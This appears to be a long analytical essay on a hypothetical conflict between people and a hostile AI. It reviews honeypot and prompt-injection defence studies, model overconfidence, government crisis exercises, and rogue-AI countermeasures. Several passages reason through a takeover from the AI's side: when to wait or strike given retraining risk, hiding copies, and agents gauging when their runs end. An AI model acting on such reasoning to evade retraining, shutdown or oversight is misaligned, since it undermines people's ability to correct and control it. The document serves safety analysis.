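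Attackers have since had two years to adapt. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, note that developers increasingly train models to reject planted instructions. The team's newer traps instead require an intruder to provide information before it can reach its goal, and use its answers to identify the model. The paper also cites *Rouxii* (2026), whose attacking agent correctly identified 97% of open-source honeypots, or decoy systems, when its instructions described the clues to look for, but only 19% without that help. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an AI that suspects a decoy can reconsider whether to continue, whereas a fixed script would carry on.

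Models with better resistance can still fail against a persistent opponent. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an attacking AI that revised its planted text after each failure. The attacker eventually got Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reveal every secret they were supposed to protect. Gemini and GPT-5.4 failed within ten rounds, while Claude took longer. Because these results depended on repeated attempts, they are less informative about whether a first attempt would work. Ordinary code that checked the model's output before releasing it stopped all 15,000 attacks it faced. An AI intruder could presumably use a similar check on its own commands.

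False information can work even when the intruder ignores planted instructions. In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) altered a website's replies so that some successful attacks looked like failures, then measured how often five models could still prove that the weakness existed. For one type of attack, the success rate fell from 44% to 0%. The models typically took 14 extra actions, but none found the evidence still available by another route. For the other two types, the rate fell less, from 84% to 59% and from 45% to 40%. The site returned false replies every time in the first case but only once or twice in the others, so the persistence of the false replies may matter more than the type of attack.

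The strongest recent results come from defences that combine lures with control of the network. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, planted fake pages and passwords in web applications. Once a visitor used one, ordinary code sent all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of 40 real applications without the defence and 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack tool already used in real intrusions, compromised 20 without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of its 40 runs against the defence were valid. On 20 new tasks, its successes fell from 15 to 0.

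In about half of its defended runs, ARTEX carried out a working attack on the copy after losing its connection to the real target. All the attackers had instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but this general warning did not protect them. The defence may have succeeded with Opus 4.8 partly because the researchers developed it on the same model and tasks. In real use, an attacker could also change its identity and start again as a new visitor.

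A lure is much less useful if the intruder has a better option. In *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a small model ignored every decoy, found a genuine leaked password and took the protected records. In a later test with another small model, closing the leak cut successful thefts from 20 out of 20 to none. Putting a fake password in place of the real one could not reduce thefts further, but it let the system identify and block the intruder in 19 of 20 runs.

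### Who owned the surroundings?

| Case | Did it work at first contact? | How general was the AI? | What could the AI lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marines and the detector | Yes, although the Marines had spent six days with it | Narrow: it looked for people | Nothing |
| Project Vend | Yes for discounts and gifts; people refined other tricks over months | A general language model working as a shopkeeper | The shop's money, but losing it did not threaten the model |
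| Mantis | Yes, against agents that did not know about it | General language models equipped with hacking tools | One attempt at a practice target |

In every case, the human side owned the place where the contest happened. The Marines chose where the robot stood. When Claudius announced that Mihir was in charge, Anthropic's staff took back control and gave the job to Seymour Cash. Mantis could plant text because the intruder had come to the defender's computers. These are advantages of the kind Hoel describes, and each would weaken if the AI acquired its own machines, money or territory.

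Ownership could also help the AI. An AI that controlled a network could feed false information to human intruders, or let them break into a copy of the system while the real one kept running.

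## Can an AI stay away from situations it handles badly?

A Go program has to answer every move on the board in front of it. An AI in an open-ended conflict could decline a contest, put it off or reach its goal by another route, and a weakness that never comes into play costs nothing. This freedom protects the AI only under three conditions:

1. **Recognition.** The AI notices that it may handle the situation badly before it commits itself.
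2. **An alternative.** It can do something else instead.
3. **A bearable price.** The alternative costs less than the risk.

KataGo could not leave the game, but it could usually have saved its ring of stones while giving up little. It didn't because it failed to recognize the danger, which its estimates did not reflect.

### Why a blind spot gives no warning

KataGo often remained over 99% confident of winning until one move before the capture. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* also scores its estimates with a measure that penalises confident mistakes. A forecast of 99% that turns out wrong receives a penalty of −ln(0.01), or about 4.6, while a forecast of 50% receives about 0.7 whatever the result. In the games KataGo lost, its error stayed above its usual level until 40 to 50 moves from the end. The attacker's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident, which suggests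 that a network with different training could detect the danger in the same positions.

KataGo chooses moves using its estimate of its chance of winning, so it avoids positions it underrates and enters those it overrates. Self-play can correct an overrated position only if the position comes up in training. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play will usually have found the easy exploits already. The remaining errors are rare in ordinary play, and KataGo's estimates don't reveal them.

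Win estimates that are accurate on average don't protect a program either. Suppose a program estimates a 99% chance of winning in each of a million positions and wins from 990,000 of them. Its estimates match its overall results even if 100 of the million positions contain a ring and it loses from every one. But an opponent who can steer each game into one of those 100 positions will always win.

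An AI can detect unusual situations more easily than ones it will handle badly, because it doesn't have to predict how well it will cope. The cardboard box with giggling Marines inside looked nothing like the people their robot had learned to detect. A system that compared each scene with its training could have flagged the box without working out what was in it. But a ring of Go stones is made of ordinary local shapes, and a single stone can complete it, so the board as a whole hardly looks different. An AI that avoided everything unusual might still end up in a position with such a ring, and it would also avoid many harmless situations.

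### Do language models know when they will fail?

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 short programming tasks, then compared the estimates with the results. Every model overestimated how often it would succeed, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, except within the Claude family.

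In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, choosing tasks so that the model could solve about half. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1. Accepting every contract or none would break even on average, while a model that predicted its results perfectly would make 50 cents per contract offered. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth, which raised its profits. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made roughly nothing. The models made approximately rational choices given their estimates of their chances of success, so their mistakes came from errors in those estimates.

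Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder tasks that required changes to several files of a real program. After one agent had written a solution, another agent running on the same model reviewed it and estimated the chance that it worked:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
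| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

An agent that is too confident by a similar amount each time can learn to lower its estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical correction removed nearly all of the average error. But the agent still could not reliably identify which tasks to avoid. Its estimate was higher for a working solution than for a failed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agents that had only read the task and the existing code did slightly better, at 62%. The sample is too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible solution makes the agent reviewing it more confident.

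Doubts that arose during the work were little help in predicting failure. Claude's confidence fell over the course of 97% of its attempts, but by about as much in the successes as in the failures. A second opinion could also mislead. Before work began, all three models made the same prediction about success on 87% of the tasks, and they were right in only 13% of those cases.

Some agents detect a problem only after it is too late to avoid it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, with the two tasks in each pair differing in one detail. In one version the agent should act, and in the other it should refuse or ask a question, for example because two documents contradict each other. An agent scored only if it got both versions right, so one that always acted or always refused would score zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and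 13 models scored below 50%. Some agents cancelled a customer's flight before finding out that they couldn't book the replacement. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping when they should.

AI agents don't always reconsider their approach after bad results. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI agents on research problems, describes an agent that called its work "in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the method it was trying to improve. The agent made its predictions after changing the code or launching a job, without checking whether the change worked.

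These models are no longer the newest, and overconfidence may not last. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports preliminary tests in which Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, but Claude Opus 5 mostly underestimated its own. Training can also help. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a small agent rewarded for confidence that matched its results learned to predict which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail.

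An agent with that skill could avoid whole types of task it does badly. It would have more trouble with a trap inside a type of task it usually does well, which is where KataGo lost. None of these studies included an opponent who picked the cases where the agent was most overconfident, so recognizing what it will do badly would probably be harder for an agent in a conflict than it was in these studies.

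### Games with no instructions

An AI has less need to avoid unfamiliar situations if it can quickly learn to handle them. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* reports the argument of games researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues that AI still struggles with any game it has never seen. It says language models do "surprisingly poorly" at such games. This claim was reasonable in the spring of 2026, but it has quickly become outdated.

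ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. The player gets a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number taken by people seeing the game for the first time. To score 100%, a model must finish every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

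Soon after the launch, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1%. The table gives later scores on games that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, keeps partly secret. The standard software carries forward only the notes a model selects, while the adapted software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

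| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard software | Adapted software |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | Not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Not given |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 4 December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 4 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| 4 December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported on 18 November that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%. ARC Prize also says that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. That figure may have changed, since the foundation revised five of its metrics after launch, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI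 score came from a harness, not the model* (2026).

Much of the improvement came from the software around the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 to keeping its reasoning between moves and condensing long histories. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% in the official test and 95.35% with this method. Defenders who test an AI in one set-up could find a weakness that disappears when someone runs the same model with different software.

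These results show that the claim that AI cannot handle new games is outdated, at least for turn-based puzzles. They are less informative about fast video games, which Togelius and colleagues also had in mind, and about hidden weaknesses. A model playing ARC-AGI-3 is not told the rules, so it has good reason to explore, and a wasted move only lowers its score. It also faces no opponent trying to mislead it about the rules.

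An AI might catch some of its own errors by checking its predictions. If an action has an unexpected result, the AI learns that its understanding of the situation is wrong while there is still time to correct it. KataGo got no such signal in the cyclic attack until the ring was almost lost.

### Luring and forcing

An AI that recognises a dangerous situation still needs another option, and its opponent can act too. The Go attackers got KataGo to build a ring without forcing it to, because KataGo rated each step as a good move. Pajkatt beat OpenAI's Dota program in a similar way, by offering a fight that the program predicted it would win.

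A trap that takes many moves depends on the AI making the same mistake every time. Suppose a trap takes 40 moves, and on each move the AI has an independent 5% chance of doing something that spoils it. The trap then works only 13% of the time (0.95^40). For the trap to work 97% of the time, as the cyclic attack did against KataGo at 4,096 visits, that chance would have to be below one in a thousand. KataGo kept failing to escape because it misjudged every position in the sequence in the same way. A second system with different weaknesses might break such a trap by overruling a single move.

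Defenders can force an AI into a situation it handles badly, even if it makes no mistake, by threatening something it must protect, such as the only data centre it runs in. The AI then has to respond, even if it can predict that it will defend the data centre badly. MaNa's raids on AlphaStar's base worked partly like this, although AlphaStar overreacted to a small threat. An AI with copies in many places could abandon one of them instead of fighting for it.

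The side that starts a conflict chooses how it begins, so a hostile AI could start with a situation it handles well. To move the conflict elsewhere, people would need to know which situations the AI handles badly and have a way to bring one about.

### Acting early or waiting

An AI can also delay, because it may later learn to handle a situation that would defeat it today. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected that a hostile AI would cooperate while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong enough to win, which he called a "treacherous turn". Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, however, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that people and AIs with conflicting goals would each have a strong incentive to disempower the other. If people can retrain or replace an AI at any time, it may lose its chance by waiting.

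A simple calculation shows when waiting pays. Let p be the AI's chance of success now and r the chance each month that its developer retrains or replaces it. If that would end its plans, waiting n months is worthwhile only if

**chance of success after n months > p / (1 − r)ⁿ**

Suppose p is 20%. If r is 10%, the AI has only a 28% chance of lasting a year, so its chance of success would have to rise above 71% to justify waiting that long. If r is 1%, its chance of success would only have to rise above 23%. Waiting is also more attractive if a replacement would have the same goals or if the AI could hide a copy of itself, and less attractive if people's defences are improving faster than the AI is.

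New models arrive quickly. ARC Prize published its results for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by 18 November TecStudio was describing GPT-6.2 Astra as OpenAI's new model. A developer may release a new model without withdrawing the old one or changing its goals, so this pace gives only a rough idea of r.

An AI would also need to know roughly how much time it had. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation in which agents, believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs, used an external "heartbeat" to find out when their runs would end. In their own tests, they asked agents to work for periods from about a minute to 60 hours, and GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs. An AI waiting for a chance to attack would need the skills involved in both findings, though neither finding shows an AI doing this.

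Overconfidence could make an AI act early even without a deadline. Suppose its real chance of success is 35%, but it believes its chance is 73%, as GPT-5.2-Codex did on average for its programming solutions. If r is 1%, it should wait a year if that would raise its real chance above 39%, but by its own estimate it would wait only for a chance above 82%. It might also overrate its future chances, which would partly cancel the effect. Barkan and colleagues think poor self-knowledge limits the danger from some kinds of misaligned AI today, but they warn that self-knowledge could improve quickly.

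### What caution costs

Suppose an AI can take a familiar route worth 60 points or an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar route is worth 100 points if it goes well and −400 if it ends in disaster. If q is the chance of disaster,

**value of the unfamiliar route = 100 × (1 − q) − 400 × q = 100 − 500q**

| Chance of disaster | Average value of the unfamiliar route | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | Unfamiliar |
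| 8% | 60 | Equal |
| 20% | 0 | Familiar |
| 50% | −150 | Familiar |

The AI should take the unfamiliar route only if the chance of disaster is below 8%, but it can only estimate that chance. If its estimate is 1% and the true chance is 50%, it will take the route and lose 150 points on average. A better decision rule wouldn't prevent this loss, because the error is in the estimate.

The AI could avoid this by always taking the familiar route. But if the true chance of disaster is 2%, the unfamiliar route is worth 90 points on average, 30 more than the familiar one. On average, after 20 refusals, the AI would be 600 points behind a rival that took the unfamiliar route each time, which is more than it would lose in a single disaster. Refusing could still be right if one disaster would end the conflict, because taking a 2% risk 20 times gives a 33% chance of at least one disaster.

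Scouting may be better than either choice. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20%, and the AI can find out in advance whether the unfamiliar route is safe. It would then earn 100 points in 80% of cases and take the familiar route for 60 points in the rest, averaging 92. The information is worth up to 32 points. The exploring that models do in ARC-AGI-3 would help if a small test could reveal the danger. Scouting fails if the AI interprets what it finds with the same faulty judgement, as KataGo did when it searched millions of positions and still lost most of its games.

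Being careful is easiest for a side that is already ahead. Shin Jin-seo could avoid fights against KataGo because his handicap stones had given him a lead. A hostile AI that started with few resources could safely pass up fewer opportunities.

Defenders could also exploit a cautious AI without finding any real weakness in it. If the AI avoids computers that look like decoys, defenders can protect genuine systems by making them look fake. The AI would then have to work out which of the apparent decoys were real traps, and the disguise alone would protect any genuine system it wrongly avoided.

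## Can either side rehearse?

Rehearsal can mean either a drill or a search for weaknesses. In a drill, a group practises its own response, such as who makes the decisions and which systems to switch off. This makes the group respond faster but doesn't reveal an opponent's weaknesses. In a weakness search, the group finds out how one particular opponent fails. The cyclic attack came from such a search, in which the attacking program could query an exact copy of KataGo.

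Governments and companies have held several drills for an AI crisis. Searching for a hostile AI's weaknesses is harder because it requires access to that AI or a very similar one. Everyday use of public models helps only to the extent that the hostile AI resembles them.

### RAND's robot insurgency

RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, describes one drill in detail in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). The two-hour exercise was run four times, beginning in spring 2025. Fifty people took part, about a third of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. They played senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the US president, and had to recommend a response.

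In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

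The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Where that left China |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| A rogue AI, meaning one outside human control | Lock down networks quickly, before it spreads further | Essential partner |

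A government can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week, so a wrong guess about who was responsible could rule out the right response. The scenario included no planted evidence, but a capable attacker would have an obvious reason to plant some. The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, and suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres, and planning how to stop dangerous robots.

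In all four runs, players wanted tools the government lacked for switching off particular machines without switching off everything, and for counterattacking. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would need to coordinate these actions. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread that far.

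The exercise is good evidence about how officials would reason, but it didn't test whether their decisions would work, because the designers had written the AI's actions in advance. They also told the players the attacker's identity at the start of the second turn, so nobody practised working it out from evidence. The players saw the need to search for the rogue model's weaknesses, and wanted to capture versions of it to study, perhaps with help from AI companies.

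Smith and colleagues planned to run the scenario again with some of the tools it had lacked, such as rapid attribution. They don't seem to have published results from a rerun yet.

### Drills in 2026

Some later exercises have dealt with accidents or people misusing AI, rather than an AI acting on its own. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

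Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran three more table-top exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had publicly backed, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival model appeared that anyone could download, with the same abilities and few safety limits.

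The officials spent time debating whether this was a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold for one beforehand. They also had no independent way to judge what the model could do and had to rely on its developer. Both problems would probably be worse with a rogue AI, which the developer might not understand either.

Two other exercises are closer to the subject. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a workshop in Washington where participants had only ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a November exercise in Estonia used AI agents in training for offensive cyber operations. Participants presumably gain experience working with such agents, which is different from facing a hostile one.

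AI companies are also running internal exercises for "the day after" a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, according to an October Axios report cited in *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026). Lawson is skeptical, arguing that American cybersecurity policy has followed the same script for thirty years and that news media treat the scenario itself as evidence of a threat. The same caution applies to RAND's exercise, which provides no evidence about how likely a robot insurgency is.

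Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little work addresses what to do after an AI has begun operating outside human control. Five months later, three US government agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. These include preparing staff to respond, checking that monitoring works, shutting down unwanted activity, and verifying containment before letting an agent resume.

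A company that followed this advice could combine a drill with a weakness search, because it has the model. It could test whether its monitors detect misbehavior by that model and whether its shutdown procedure stops the model. No government in the RAND or European exercises could do this.

### Three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, who also worked on the robot insurgency exercise, considers three measures the United States could take, alone and at short notice, against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. All three are so destructive or risky that only an extreme threat could justify them.

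A nuclear warhead detonated high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can induce damaging voltages in electronics. The field from a single explosion exceeds 75% of its maximum strength over only about 100,000 km². Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million km², at that strength would therefore take about 150 explosions, with enough time between them for the atmosphere to recover. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, so the computers inside might survive. To other nuclear powers, the explosions would look exactly like a first strike.

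The easiest way to shut down the internet may be to target the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting physical connections would be harder, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables. Any shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

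**Specialised AI tools.** One proposed tool, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another, a "hunter/killer AI", would find and delete the rogue AI. It could use whole data centres while its target had to steal computing power. Vermeer worries that a tool independent enough to win might also escape human control.

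Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not be effective, though specialised AI seems more promising. He also concludes that countries should coordinate before a crisis, because acting alone at the last minute is risky and unlikely to be enough. In his view, the shortage of good tools makes prevention especially important.

The options also differ in how much people could try beforehand:

| Option | What people could test | What would remain untested |
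|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Individual devices and building materials | The effect on a whole country, which Vermeer thinks is probably unknowable without setting one off |
| Internet shutdown | Procedures on an isolated network; accidental outages also give some information | A global shutdown, since a full trial would cause the harm it was meant to measure |
| Specialised AI | Repeated contests against a stand-in on a closed network | Performance against the real rogue AI |

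Only the specialised AI could train the way the Go attackers did. But it would learn to beat the stand-in it trained against and might fail against a different version, just as the original cyclic attacker failed against KataGo after its first repair. Vermeer's paper leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to one data centre, which would be much easier to practise.

### What an exercise leaves out

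An exercise contains only the moves its designers allow. The US military learned this in Millennium Challenge 2002, a war game that involved about 13,500 people and cost $250 million. Micah Zenko describes the game in *Red Team* (2015). Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the imaginary enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the American side couldn't intercept them, then launched a surprise attack with missiles and small boats. The attack sank an aircraft carrier and more than a dozen other ships in the simulation.

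The controllers refloated the fleet and carried on, with new limits on Van Riper. For example, he could no longer shoot at some of the aircraft bringing in American troops. He gave up his command in protest, and the American side went on to win.

General Peter Pace, then the second most senior officer in the US military, defended the restart by pointing out that a force killed on the first day would otherwise have spent the remaining 13 days doing nothing. This makes sense if the exercise was meant as a drill, since thousands of people had come to practise. But Van Riper had looked for a weakness and found one, and the restart removed his discovery from the game.

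Designers of AI exercises also have to guess what a system more intelligent than themselves would do. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a game in Washington based on AI 2027, a forecast in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. When the AI openly went rogue, the players carried out an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The players largely agreed that it would probably find a way to expand its power again, so they had lost.

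Nobody had to carry out the AI's comeback, though. The players judged the position by what they believed such a system could do, and a group with other beliefs might have called it a win. According to *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, a facilitator from the team behind the forecast guides these games, and that guidance may also affect what the imaginary AI achieves.

People who test a real model don't have to invent its moves, but the hostile system might be a later version or the same model running with different software. Changing the software made a large difference on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

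### The AI has no practice at a takeover either

A hostile AI would face many of the same problems, because no AI has ever taken over the world. It might try to prepare by simulating the conflict. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that a simulation can't supply missing facts about the world, since it contains only what its maker already knows or assumes.

Go programs became superhuman by playing against themselves because a simulated game of Go is a real game of Go. The rules contain everything that matters. Simulating a country is different, and running the simulation more often doesn't help with the facts it gets wrong. If an event has probability p in the simulation and t in reality, then after N simulated runs

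**average squared error = p(1 − p) / N + (p − t)²**

The first term is bad luck in the simulated runs, which shrinks as N grows. The second is the simulation's own error, which doesn't.

An AI planning to disable a power grid might run a simulation in which the engineers fail to restart the grid by hand 80% of the time. If the real engineers have a paper manual that nobody has scanned, they might fail only 20% of the time. Increasing the number of runs from 100 to a million would then reduce the typical error in the AI's estimate only from 60.1 percentage points to 60.0.

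The AI could learn about the manual in other ways, perhaps by emailing the power company. Lee's argument is therefore strongest for facts that nobody can look up, such as how a government would react to an unprecedented attack. The blogger titotal (2024) similarly argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that an AI could learn many of the things it needs to know only through a great deal of experimentation, which might expose it.

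### Would the first attempt come too early?

In an essay, titotal argues that if many AIs are secretly planning a takeover, the first to attack will probably be one that has badly underestimated the task, and that its attempt will fail and warn everyone.

In titotal's simplest model, a thousand hostile AIs each need ten years of preparation to have, say, an 80% chance of winning. Their estimates of the time needed average ten years, with a standard deviation of two. Most estimates are close to the truth, but the AI with the lowest one attacks first, most often after about 3.8 years.

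The effect depends on the number of AIs. If each has an even chance of underestimating the time, and their errors are independent, then with k AIs

**chance that nobody attacks too early = (½)ᵏ**

With ten AIs, this is about one in a thousand. With three, it is one in eight.

In a second model, developers release better AIs over five years. The time an AI needs before attacking falls from ten years to one, and the AIs' estimates of that time become more accurate. The median first attack comes after 1.7 years and is 7.6 years premature, because the worst forecasters are released first.

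AIs' errors may not be independent, however. The forecasting study described earlier found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models. If every pair of AIs has a correlation of r, then in the thousand-AI model

**average time of the first attack = 10 − 2 × 3.24 × √(1 − r)**

Here 3.24 is the average number of standard deviations by which the lowest of a thousand independent estimates falls below the mean. The first attack comes at 3.5 years if the AIs' errors are independent, and at 6.9 years if they have a correlation of 0.77, which is still early but by much less. If all thousand AIs were copies with identical judgement, there would be only one estimate, as likely to be too long as too short.

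The warning could fail to come in other ways. titotal accepts that the argument fails if an AI goes from harmless to unbeatable very quickly, but considers this unlikely. The argument also fails if the time an AI needs to defeat humanity falls from 100 years to one over a 50-year period. The early AIs are overconfident but still expect to need decades, so later, more capable ones overtake them.

An early attack also works as a warning only if people understand what happened. In RAND's scenario, the government took a week to establish that an AI was responsible. titotal grants that a laughable first attempt might make people complacent, but thinks a series of increasingly serious ones would not. He advises people who fear an unbeatable AI to prepare defences against weaker ones, since those are likely to attack first.

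### Practising the parts

An AI can become better at a takeover without rehearsing a whole one. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks and defence. In this one, both OpenAI models compromised a hardened company network without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168 per run, so a thousand runs would cost about $168,000.

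The test was easier than a real attack in one important way, because no defenders were active on the network. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The result shows that AIs can do the technical part of a break-in very reliably. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen once people noticed and began to respond, which is where Lee's argument applies. A model also doesn't become more skilled by taking such a test unless someone trains it on the results or it can keep notes.

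Practising parts of a plan could help an AI, but the steps it can't practise would still limit its chance of success. As a rough illustration, suppose a plan has ten steps that all have to work, and the AI can practise nine of them. If practice raises the chance of success at each of the nine from 90% to 99%, and the unpractised step works 30% of the time, the plan's chance of success rises from about 12% to 27%. More practice could never raise it above 30%. The AI would do better to find several ways of carrying out the unpractised step, provided that one failure didn't alert its opponents to the rest.

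| What needs practice | Defenders | A hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| Making decisions and coordinating | Yes, in drills such as RAND's | Yes, if many copies can work together on simulated tasks |
| Attacking and defending networks | Yes, on test networks, including against AI attackers | Yes, but the December test had no active defenders |
| Finding the opponent's weaknesses | Partly, on public models or a captured copy | Partly, by reading about people and dealing with them |
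| Large-scale physical measures | Only in parts, such as testing devices against a pulse | Only in parts, since disabling a real power grid would expose it |
| The whole conflict | No | No |

Neither side can replay the other's decisions as the Go attackers replayed KataGo's. The AI may still have an advantage in finding weaknesses, because laws, power grids and government procedures often stay the same for years, while AI developers release new models within months. Published exercises could help it too. Anyone can read Smith and colleagues' list of the capabilities the US government lacks, and a future model may well have it in its training data.

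Later AIs could also learn from a failed attack if it became public, by reading about which step exposed it. titotal's warning therefore helps people only if they learn more from the failure than the next AI does. They would have a good chance of that if they stopped the attack themselves, because they would have the detailed records and could choose how much to publish.

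## What counts as winning in an open-ended conflict?

In Go, capturing one large group usually decides the game, and the rules make the result final. An open-ended conflict has no such rules, so an exploit wins only one fight within it. The loser may be able to absorb the loss, repair the damage or strike back somewhere else.

Suppose a hostile AI runs on 1,000 stolen computers and doubles that number every week. Every four weeks, people use an exploit that shuts down 90% of them. The AI has 16,000 computers just before the first strike and 1,600 after it. Four weeks later it has 25,600, and the second strike leaves 2,560. People win each engagement by a wide margin, yet the AI is 60% larger after each strike than after the one before. If the AI multiplies its size by g between strikes, a strike makes lasting progress only if it destroys more than this share of the AI:

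**1 − 1/g**

Here g is 16, so the threshold is 93.75%. If the exploit worked only once, the AI would be back to its old size in just over three weeks.

Something similar happened to the United States in Vietnam. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) multiplies each side's population by its armed forces and puts the American advantage at about 53 to 1, even after halving the American total to allow for other commitments. American forces won nearly all the pitched battles. North Vietnam's leaders studied those defeats and shifted more effort to guerrilla warfare, where American firepower was less effective. Arreguín-Toft judges that the North had lost militarily by 1969, but it waited, American opinion turned against the war, and the United States withdrew in 1973.

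### Who needs only one success?

People disagree about which side has the harder task. Some say the AI does, because it must succeed completely, as the lone agent must in Hoel's "Conquer the World" game, while people need only stop it. Others say people must succeed every time, while the AI needs one success. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* supports the second view by comparing superintelligent AI to a distant space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs and can't always fix with a software update.

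The claims rest on different assumptions about what happens after a loss:

| | The AI must succeed completely | The AI needs one success |
|---|---|---|
| After the AI fails | People find every copy, and nobody builds another hostile AI | A backup copy survives, or a later AI tries again |
| After people lose | They repair the damage and keep fighting | The harm is irreversible |

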